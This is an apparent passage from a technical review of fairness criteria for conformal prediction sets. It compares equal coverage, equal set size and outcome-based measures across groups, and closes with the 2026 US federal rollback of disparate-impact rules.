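The method allows for uncertainty by comparing an upper bound for one group with a lower bound for another. If k of a group's n calibration scores are at or below the threshold, the bounds are k/(n+1) and (k+1)/(n+1). These bounds are too close together to account for ordinary sampling error. With 99 cases they are one percentage point apart, but an estimated rate near 90% has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The gap between groups in new data can therefore exceed c, and it did so slightly in an experiment on a social network with few labelled cases.

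In another experiment, Vadlamani and colleagues used census data with four income brackets and nine racial groups. They applied the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which the lowest group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. With a score that adds up label probabilities, the worst ratio rose from 0.397 to 0.797, and the average set grew from 2.21 brackets to 2.67. (The formula printed for this test compares how often sets omit a label, while the accompanying description refers to selection rates, so the exact meaning of the ratios is unclear.)

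One variant comes closer to measuring informativeness. It compares how much a label's presence in the set raises the probability that the label is true:

P(y true | y in set, a) − P(y true | a)

On census data with six levels of education, the largest difference between groups in this quantity fell from 0.411 to 0.093, while the average set grew from 2.98 labels to 3.24. However, the quantity is zero for every group if every set contains all the labels, so a developer can equalise it by giving every group larger, less informative sets.

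*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their records. For each group and label, every hospital sends a central server figures based on how many of its calibration scores are at or below the threshold. The server combines these figures into bounds on the gap.

Combining data in this way makes the bounds looser. With K organisations and a limit of c, the method needs at least 2K/c calibration cases for each combination of group and listed label, or it has to include that label in every set. At a limit of 0.1, that is 20 cases for one organisation and 960 for 48. In a test of demographic parity on the education data, divided between four regions, sets averaged 5.0 of the six labels with a limit of 0.1 and 4.0 with a limit of 0.2. Using group membership for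 new cases reduced these averages to 4.8 and 3.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test equal opportunity on photographs of skin conditions because, they argued, some conditions are more common in people with certain skin types. This is a better argument against demographic parity, which they did test. Equal opportunity compares only people who have the condition, so it can still be applied when disease rates differ between skin types, although a rare condition may leave too few cases to calibrate on.

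Of these criteria, demographic parity for a favourable label is the most closely tied to outcomes. If an employer interviews every applicant whose prediction set contains "qualified", groups that receive the label at equal rates are interviewed at equal rates. The effect on hiring is uncertain if a recruiter only consults the sets.

### Sets that would be the same in another group

Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, argue that a method can satisfy a criterion for groups and still be biased against particular individuals. They require each person's set to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group:

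C(x_a, a) = C(x_b, b)

Here x_a and x_b are the features the same person would have as a member of each group. Finding them requires a causal model of how the protected attribute affects the other features.

The method computes a label's score for every version of the person and averages the results. If "surgeon" scores 0.6 for a woman's biography and 0.8 for the male version, both get 0.7. Pooled calibration on the averaged scores then gives the usual overall coverage.

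Guldogan and colleagues tested this on online biographies with 28 professions and a coverage target of 97.5%. They scored the difference between the two versions' prediction sets from 0 (identical) to 1 (no labels in common). The average difference was 0.199 with ordinary conformal prediction and zero with averaged scores, while the average set size grew from 3.31 labels to 3.49.

The difference was certain to be zero because the test used the same hypothetical biographies as the method. When the researchers added noise to the biographies' numerical representations, the difference was 0.109, a little over half the original figure. Even without noise, these representations are approximations. The researchers made them by separating out the gender-related part of each text's representation and reversing it.

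The theory assumes that the background factors behind a person's features can be worked out from those features and the person's group, and that these factors have the same distribution in every group. Counterfactually fair sets would then depend only on the background factors, so every group would receive sets of the same average size, and any given label would appear equally often in each group's sets. This would equalise informativeness, as measured by set size, but coverage could still differ because the groups' true labels may differ.

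The criterion also treats every effect of group membership as unfair. Ancestry is medically relevant to Tay-Sachs, for example, but the criterion would not let the prediction set change with it. Guldogan and colleagues suggest that future methods could exclude only some causal paths from group membership to the prediction, but somebody would still have to decide which paths are unfair.

### Set sizes within finer strata

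Group-wise calibration can still leave very large gaps in coverage within occupations. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao and colleagues report a test on biographies with 28 occupations and a 90% coverage target. Among people whose true occupation was "model", the sets contained the right label for 90% of women but only 41% of men.

Average set sizes can mislead in a different way, as in the earlier clinic example of Simpson's paradox. Gao and colleagues divide the overall size gap between groups a and b into two parts:

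Δ = Σ_z π_a(z) Δ_z + Σ_z [π_a(z) − π_b(z)] V_b(z)

Here z is a stratum, such as an occupation or a level of education, and π_a(z) is the share of group a in that stratum. Δ_z is the size gap within the stratum, and V_b(z) is group b's average set size there. The first sum reflects differences between people in the same stratum, and the second reflects differences in the groups' composition.

At the clinic, women's sets were 0.2 labels smaller than men's in both routine and complex cases. They were still 0.7 labels larger overall, because 70% of women had complex cases, compared with 20% of men. The first sum is −0.2 and the second is (0.3 − 0.8) × 1.4 + (0.7 − 0.2) × 3.2 = 0.9. They add up to 0.7.

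Gao and colleagues remove the effect of composition by reweighting the people in the average, without changing their prediction sets. They estimate e, the probability that someone with a given profile belongs to group a. Each member of group a gets weight 1−e, and each member of group b gets weight e. If 80 women (group a) and 20 men (group b) share a profile, e is 0.8, so each woman gets weight 0.2 and each man 0.8, and both groups have a total weight of 16.

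With equal numbers of women and men at the clinic and case complexity as the profile, the weights make routine cases 58% of each group. Women's sets now average 1.95 labels and men's 2.15, a gap of 0.2, the same as within each kind of case. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used the classifier's probabilities as the profile, so they compared people with similar predicted probabilities.

They tested this on census data from 2014 to 2018, predicting occupation and comparing women and men within levels of education. Before reweighting, the overall gap in set size and the gap within an education level had opposite signs in 930 comparisons, 400 of them substantial disagreements (the product of the two gaps exceeded 0.02 in absolute value). After reweighting, the signs differed in 614 comparisons, but only one disagreement was substantial. These counts overstate the evidence, because many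 comparisons differ only by a tenth of a percentage point in target coverage.

The original gap still matters alongside the reweighted one, because women at the clinic receive larger sets on average, which gives their doctors more labels to consider.

### Adjusting coverage within strata

The score adjustment in *Tilted Mondrian* can target gaps in coverage instead of gaps in set size. It then works as follows:

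1. On separate data, measure each group's coverage in every stratum.
2. In each stratum, consider raising the scores of the group with higher coverage and lowering those of the group with lower coverage.
3. Reject any adjustment that changes a group's overall coverage, widens a gap, lowers coverage where a group is behind, or costs a group more than one percentage point where it is ahead.
4. Choose the adjustment that leaves the smallest worst gap, then calibrate each group on fresh data.

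When the strata are true occupations, a new person's stratum is unknown, so the method adjusts the score of each candidate label. For example, lowering the score of "model" for men adds that label to more men's prediction sets. Each group keeps its coverage guarantee, but the other limits hold only on the data used to choose the adjustment.

These restrictions limit how far a gap can shrink. If a group's overall coverage must stay the same, any gain in one stratum has to come from strata where the group is ahead. The largest possible reduction in a stratum's gap is the gap itself or

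ε × (1 + s/π)

whichever is smaller. Here ε is the permitted loss, π is the share of the disadvantaged group in that stratum, and s is the share of the same group in strata where it is ahead. Suppose men are behind in an occupation that employs 5% of them and ahead in occupations that employ 40%. With a permitted loss of one point, the gap can fall by at most 1 × (1 + 0.40/0.05) = 9 points.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 20 random divisions of the data, using one minus the label's probability as the score:

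| Task | Groups | Strata | Worst gap before | Worst gap after | Better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Sex | Occupation | 17.2 points | 10.4 points | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| Census, occupation | Sex | Education | 4.4 points | 2.3 points | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| Census, income | Race | Education | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 10 / 1 / 9 |
| Time-use survey | Sex | Employment | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 2 / 10 / 8 |

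The method worked consistently where the original gap was large, and it changed average set sizes by less than 0.01 labels. The original gaps in the last two tasks were small and may have been partly noise, in which case the adjustments would not carry over to new data. With a score that adds up label probabilities, the income task had a larger gap of 9.1 points, which the method reduced to 6.9, with an improvement in all 20 divisions.

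Results for single occupations are less dependable. In the 28-occupation test, the gap between male and female paralegals fell from 21.3 points to 0.9. On the data used to choose the adjustment, it had fallen only from 25.0 points to 14.4, so some of the improvement in the test was probably luck.

A developer could instead calibrate every combination of group and stratum separately. In 289 of 320 trials across all four tasks and four scores, this lowered coverage by more than one point for some group that had been ahead, compared with 103 trials for the adjusted scores. Such losses are not necessarily a fault. If coverage is 98% for women in an occupation and 82% for men, bringing both to 90% means lowering women's coverage by eight points, which exceeds Gao and colleagues' one-point limit.

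## What ought to be equal: reliability, informativeness or outcomes

Supporters of equalised coverage want the stated coverage rate to be true for every group. Critics reply that a true rate may still be of little use, and that developers should equalise set size or the benefit people get from the sets. The two sides disagree about what developers owe the people affected by a decision aid, so experiments alone cannot settle the question. But part of the answer depends on how much worse it is to miss the right label than to check another wrong one, which developers can estimate.

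### An equally reliable statement

In the earlier example with an easy and a hard group, equal set sizes left coverage at 100% in the easy group and 80% in the hard one. A doctor who reads "90%" on the screen is misinformed about both. For patients in the hard group, the sets omit the true diagnosis twice as often as she expects. She could not tell this from the sets, because they average 2.8 labels in both groups, which suggests that the predictions are equally uncertain.

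Romano and colleagues object to masking such a gap in information because decision-makers could act on it. A long list can itself be useful. Hullman and colleagues note that a doctor who sees an ambiguous prediction may decide to gather more evidence. If the model cannot distinguish between four diagnoses, a doctor who is shown only some of them might not order a test that she would have had reason to order after seeing all four.

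A developer can also guarantee coverage without knowing who will use the classifier. A company that sells a classifier to 200 hospitals can guarantee 90% coverage in each group, provided that each hospital's patients resemble the calibration cases. It cannot make a comparable guarantee about the doctors' accuracy, because it cannot foresee how doctors at each hospital will interpret the prediction sets.

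However, a developer can report coverage honestly without making it equal. The developer could keep a single threshold and display "100%" for one group and "80%" for the other. Supporters of equal coverage who reject this solution have to argue that a patient with 80% coverage is worse off even if her doctor knows the figure. That is plausible, since the set is twice as likely to omit her disease as it would be at 90% coverage, but it is an argument about consequences.

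The guarantee also sets only a minimum coverage level for each group, which is easier to defend than strict equality. Lowering the easy group's coverage from 100% to 90% makes its prediction sets smaller but does not help the hard group.

### Equally useful sets

A prediction set that lists every label has 100% coverage but is uninformative, so coverage cannot be all that matters. In the example, both groups have 90% coverage, but the sets rule out an average of 2.85 of the four labels in the easy group and only 0.6 in the hard group. Critics find it odd to call this equal treatment just because both groups have the same coverage guarantee.

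Cresswell and colleagues also say it would be unacceptable if a doctor's use of prediction sets left some protected groups with worse outcomes than they would have had without the sets. This condition differs from equality because it allows one group to gain more than another, as long as no group is harmed. In their trial, group-wise sets may have broken this condition for older people, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

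Liu and colleagues recommend equalising set size, but they classify it, like coverage, as procedural rather than as an outcome. The case for equalising it therefore depends on evidence that similar set sizes lead to similar benefits, and that evidence is mixed.

Equal size can also be wasteful. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would cover everyone in the easy group with an average of 1.5 labels. The equal-size policy gives them an average of 2.8, and the extra 1.3 labels are all wrong. This makes the easy group worse off for the sake of equality without helping the hard group, which philosophers call levelling down. To avoid this, a developer would have to shorten the hard group's sets by improving the model, or accept a difference in size.

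### Equally good results

Liu and colleagues judge the whole decision process, of which the prediction set is only one step. They want to separate measures that are "merely performative" from those that lead to fair results. They advise developers to decide, before building a system, which criteria they will not compromise on, and to measure both the sets and the resulting decisions throughout development. On this view, if doctors served both groups equally well with sets of unequal coverage and size, neither inequality would matter in itself.

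Choosing which results to measure is harder. The trials measured accuracy, but Hullman and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy is a poor general measure of a decision. First, a well-reasoned decision can be wrong through bad luck, as when a doctor correctly concludes from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Second, some errors do more harm than others, so it may be right to investigate a possible melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely.

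Luck mostly averages out over thousands of cases, but some errors still do more harm than others. Suppose prediction sets help doctors recognise harmless rashes in one group and melanomas in another. Even if accuracy rose equally in both groups, the gains in health would be very unequal. A study of outcomes therefore needs to weight errors by the harm they do, and people may disagree about those weights as much as they do about coverage.

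Hullman and colleagues also warn against generalising from a single experiment about which coverage level or algorithm is best. Each hospital would therefore have to test outcomes itself, whereas checking coverage by group requires only labelled cases.

### Putting a price on misses and labels

Suppose that each label in a set adds a loss of 1, for the effort of checking it, and that a set without the true label adds a further loss of c, so that c is the number of labels worth checking to avoid one miss. Hullman and colleagues offer some support for counting a loss for each label, citing economic models in which attention takes effort and a short list saves the effort of considering every possibility.

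The costs per case in the example are:

| Policy | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 0.1c + 1.15 | 0.1c + 3.4 |
| Equal size | 2.8 | 0.2c + 2.8 |

For the hard group, equal set size gives 0.6 fewer labels per case but adds ten misses per 100 cases. If one miss is as bad as c extra labels, equal size is better for this group only when 0.1c is less than 0.6, so c must be below 6. The easy group does better under equal coverage as long as c is below 16.5. Both groups therefore do better under equal coverage when c is between 6 and 16.5.

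The gap between the groups is always 2.25 under equal coverage, while under equal size it is 0.2c. Equal coverage therefore gives the smaller gap once c exceeds 11.25. Some values show how the comparison changes:

| c | Equal coverage, easy | Equal coverage, hard | Equal size, easy | Equal size, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.45 | 3.70 | 2.80 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 4.40 | 2.80 | 4.80 |
| 14 | 2.55 | 4.80 | 2.80 | 5.60 |
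| 100 | 11.15 | 13.40 | 2.80 | 22.80 |

At c = 10, someone who looked only at the gap would choose equal size because its gap is smaller (2.0 against 2.25), even though it leaves both groups worse off.

Routine sorting, such as tagging photographs in an archive, belongs near the top of the table. If the archivist can easily correct a wrong tag later, a miss might be only as bad as having to check three labels. The hard group then does slightly better with shorter, less reliable sets, which supports the critics of equal coverage. Equal coverage still has the lower average loss, by 0.525 per case at every value of c, because both policies miss 10% of cases overall and equal coverage uses fewer labels.

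In diagnosis, if a test to rule out one more disease costs £20 and a missed disease does £2,000 worth of harm, the ratio of harm to test cost, c, is 100. Moving from equal set size to equal coverage then cuts the hard group's cost from 22.8 to 13.4 but raises the easy group's from 2.8 to 11.15. The average cost is almost the same under both policies, but equal coverage divides the misses evenly between the groups, while equal size puts all of them on the group that the model already serves worse.

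But at c = 100, a 90% target is a mistake, because testing everyone in the hard group for all four diseases would cost only 4 per case, and full coverage in the easy group would cost 1.5. If the developer could choose each threshold freely, the lowest-cost choice for any c above 6 would be full coverage in both groups, with sets averaging 1.5 labels in the easy group and 4 in the hard one. At c = 3, it would be 80% coverage in the easy group and 40% in the hard one, with many empty sets. The cost of errors determines both choices. The first happens to equalise coverage, and the second equalises neither coverage nor set size.

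The same arithmetic applies to published results. In Zhou and Sesia's Nursery experiment with 1,000 cases, the larger sets that their method gave the hard group were worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 3.8 extra labels. For Black college graduates in Rafe and Das's survey data, the benefit and harm of a separate threshold balance when a miss is as bad as about 7.6 extra labels.

These calculations are only illustrations. They penalise every label in a set equally, although people in the trials benefited most from sets with just one label. They also treat every set that omits the right answer as equally bad, although a doctor who can choose an answer outside the set may still find the right one.

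### What coverage does for a cautious user

Decision theory can replace the single price c with a separate cost for each combination of action and disease. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask how a cautious person should act if a prediction set is all she has to go on. Suppose a doctor faces these losses:

| Action | Cold | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
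|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| Give antibiotics | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Admit to hospital | 6 | 5 | 4 |

She looks up each action's worst loss among the diseases in the set, and picks the action whose worst loss is smallest. If the set contains only a cold, she sends the patient home. If it contains a cold and pneumonia, the worst losses are 8 for sending the patient home, 2 for antibiotics and 6 for admission, so she gives antibiotics. If it contains all three diseases, she admits the patient, with a loss of at most 6.

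Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is the best available for someone who wants a limit on her loss that holds with probability 1−α, knows only the coverage guarantee, and plans for the least favourable population consistent with it. The proof requires α to be below 50%. Her loss stays within the limit whenever the set contains the true disease, so with 90% coverage the limit holds at least 90% of the time. If coverage in the hard group is 80%, the limit could fail for one in five of those patients.

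This supports equal coverage, but the contents of the set also matter because they determine whether the promised limit is 0, 2 or 6. The number of labels is a poor guide to that limit, so equalising it would be the wrong goal for this user. Adding sinusitis to a set that contains only a cold would not change the limit if sending the patient home were just as safe for both. The sets that Kiyani and colleagues find optimal contain every label for which the chosen action stays within the promised limit, including unlikely ones.

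The theory extends to guarantees for groups, including overlapping ones, so that the promise holds at least 90% of the time in each. Without that requirement, the best sets can have very unequal coverage. Their coverage for a person with features x is

t(x) = argmax over s of [θ(x,s) + βs]

where θ(x,s) is the best utility that an action can guarantee with probability s, and β is a price for coverage that makes the average come out at 90%. More coverage goes to cases where it takes little away from the promised result.

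For example, suppose a doctor can limit the loss for easy patients to 0 with 95% probability or to 2 with certainty. For hard patients, she can limit it to 4 with 85% probability or to 8 with certainty. If the groups are equally large, the best policy with 90% overall coverage gives easy patients 95% coverage and hard patients 85%, and the promised limits average 2. If she must reach at least 90% in both groups and treats everyone within a group alike, the limit for hard patients rises to 8 and the average to 4. Caution therefore doesn't justify equal coverage without the further moral premise that nobody should face more than a certain risk of a loss above the promised limit.

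### When the set leaves out a disaster

A doctor who considers only the diseases in the set ignores what happens when the set is wrong. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, call such a rule brittle if she cares about her average loss, because a rare miss may be catastrophic. They calculate the worst average loss of an action as

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

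and drop the second term if the loss outside is smaller. Suppose the set contains a cold and pneumonia, and coverage is 90%. Antibiotics score 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.8 because the patient might have a clot. Admission scores 6, so the doctor should admit the patient even though the clot is not in the set. At 98% coverage, antibiotics score only 3.96 and become the better choice.

The right action can thus depend on the coverage rate, so a false rate can lead to the wrong one. If the screen shows 98% but coverage in this patient's group is 80%, the doctor gives antibiotics and expects an average loss of at most 3.96, when the true limit is 21.6. This is perhaps the best argument for making the stated rate true in each group, although displaying each group's actual rate would also prevent the mistake.

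The formula assumes that coverage holds for every patient, which is unattainable. Wang and Dobriban use this assumption only to derive the rule, which they then apply to sets with ordinary overall coverage. In their tests, which included medical diagnosis, the method reduced critical mistakes, especially when errors outside the set caused large losses.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires coverage separately for each action, so the decisions determine the groups. Suppose a clinic sends 100 of 1,000 patients home and treats the rest. If the prediction sets miss the true disease for 40 of the patients sent home and 60 of the others, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% among those sent home, who may be the people most in need of protection. The clinic could have equal coverage for women and men and still have this problem in both groups.

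The problem is different again when the action changes the outcome. A doctor choosing between two drugs needs a set of likely results for each. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, argue that the coverage guarantee should hold for the result of the drug she chooses. Separate 90% guarantees for the two drugs do not ensure 90% coverage of that result. If each drug's set is too optimistic for a different tenth of patients, and she therefore gives those patients that drug, the sets cover only 80% of the actual results. Zheng and Jin's method corrects for this and achieved higher utility than existing methods in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment.

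### Do users need a coverage guarantee?

Hullman and colleagues doubt that coverage is what most decision-makers need. A set does not show which of its labels are more likely, so someone who wants good results on average has no single best way to use it. Even the cautious rule may not suit a particular clinic. And if the doctor has examined the patient and has information that the model lacks, the model's probabilities are wrong from her point of view.

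How much a group's coverage matters depends on how people use the stated rate. One user in Hullman and colleagues' analysis takes it literally. Suppose three diseases have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with a stated coverage of 95% contains the last two. This user divides the 95% between them in proportion to their priors, giving them 63% and 32%, and leaves 5% for the first disease. If coverage in the patient's group is actually 80%, the same method with the correct rate would give them 53% and 27%, and leave 20% for the first. The method is not quite sound even with the correct rate, but a wrong rate makes the result worse.

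Another user has learned from experience how often each set occurs with each disease, so the stated guarantee matters to her only indirectly. She could use sets with unequal coverage well if she had enough experience with each group, but she is least likely to have it with small minorities, whom she rarely sees.

Hullman and colleagues suggest first fixing a minimum level of usefulness, such as a limit on set size, and then making coverage as high as possible, which reverses the usual priorities. Applied across groups, this could mean giving everyone sets short enough to use and reporting how reliable they are. That would suit the archivist better than the doctor, who may prefer a long list to a short one that leaves out a blood clot.

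### Thresholds that depend on a protected attribute

Group-wise calibration uses each person's group when making a prediction, so a woman and a man with identical predicted probabilities can receive different sets. Equalising set size has the same drawback if the developer uses a separate threshold for each group, such as 0.76 and 0.80 in the example.

Romano and colleagues accept that the law sometimes forbids this, but they defend it partly with examples from medicine, where doctors in 2019 routinely used race in diagnosis and prescribing. They quote the claim by Risch and others that "identical treatment is not equal treatment". They also expect that race may stop being useful once researchers understand the molecular causes of disease and can measure them accurately in patients.

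Liu and colleagues advise developers not to condition on protected groups because doing so tends to make set sizes less equal. Label-clustered calibration and the method of Vadlamani and colleagues both avoid such conditioning when making predictions. But a developer who never collects the protected attribute cannot check whether these methods treat the groups fairly.

### Disparate impact in American law in 2026

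American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Setting a separate threshold for each race may be disparate treatment, and a shared threshold that works badly for one race may have a disparate impact. In law, disparate impact concerns harms such as lost jobs, whereas the trials measured differences in accuracy gains.

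In 2026, the federal government abandoned much of the doctrine of disparate impact. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The office objected that they create liability for effects alone and "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making".

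Other agencies acted in the following months:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department said it would no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that it is removing provisions from its regulations under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race or national origin.
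- The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The Department of Health and Human Services eliminated disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI in a final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) described in October.

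The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, which Vadlamani and colleagues used as a fairness target.

These steps leave the doctrine in place, because Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991 and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. But the opinion proposes a much narrower reading, under which employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective, less harmful alternative exists.

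Under that reading, a job applicant would struggle to challenge a recruiter's pooled prediction sets, because she would have to separate the effect of the threshold from the effects of the classifier and of differences between the applicants. Liu and colleagues describe substantive fairness as the predominant approach in regulation, but that description fits American federal policy much less well after the changes of 2026.

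Equalised coverage gains little from the change. The agencies mainly object that liability for unequal results encourages decisions based on race, and a separate threshold for each race uses race explicitly. A developer could reply that the threshold changes only the information a decision-maker receives, and that it makes the stated rate true for everyone. Whether a court would accept this is uncertain, and the answer may differ for thresholds based on age or sex, which fall under other statutes and standards.
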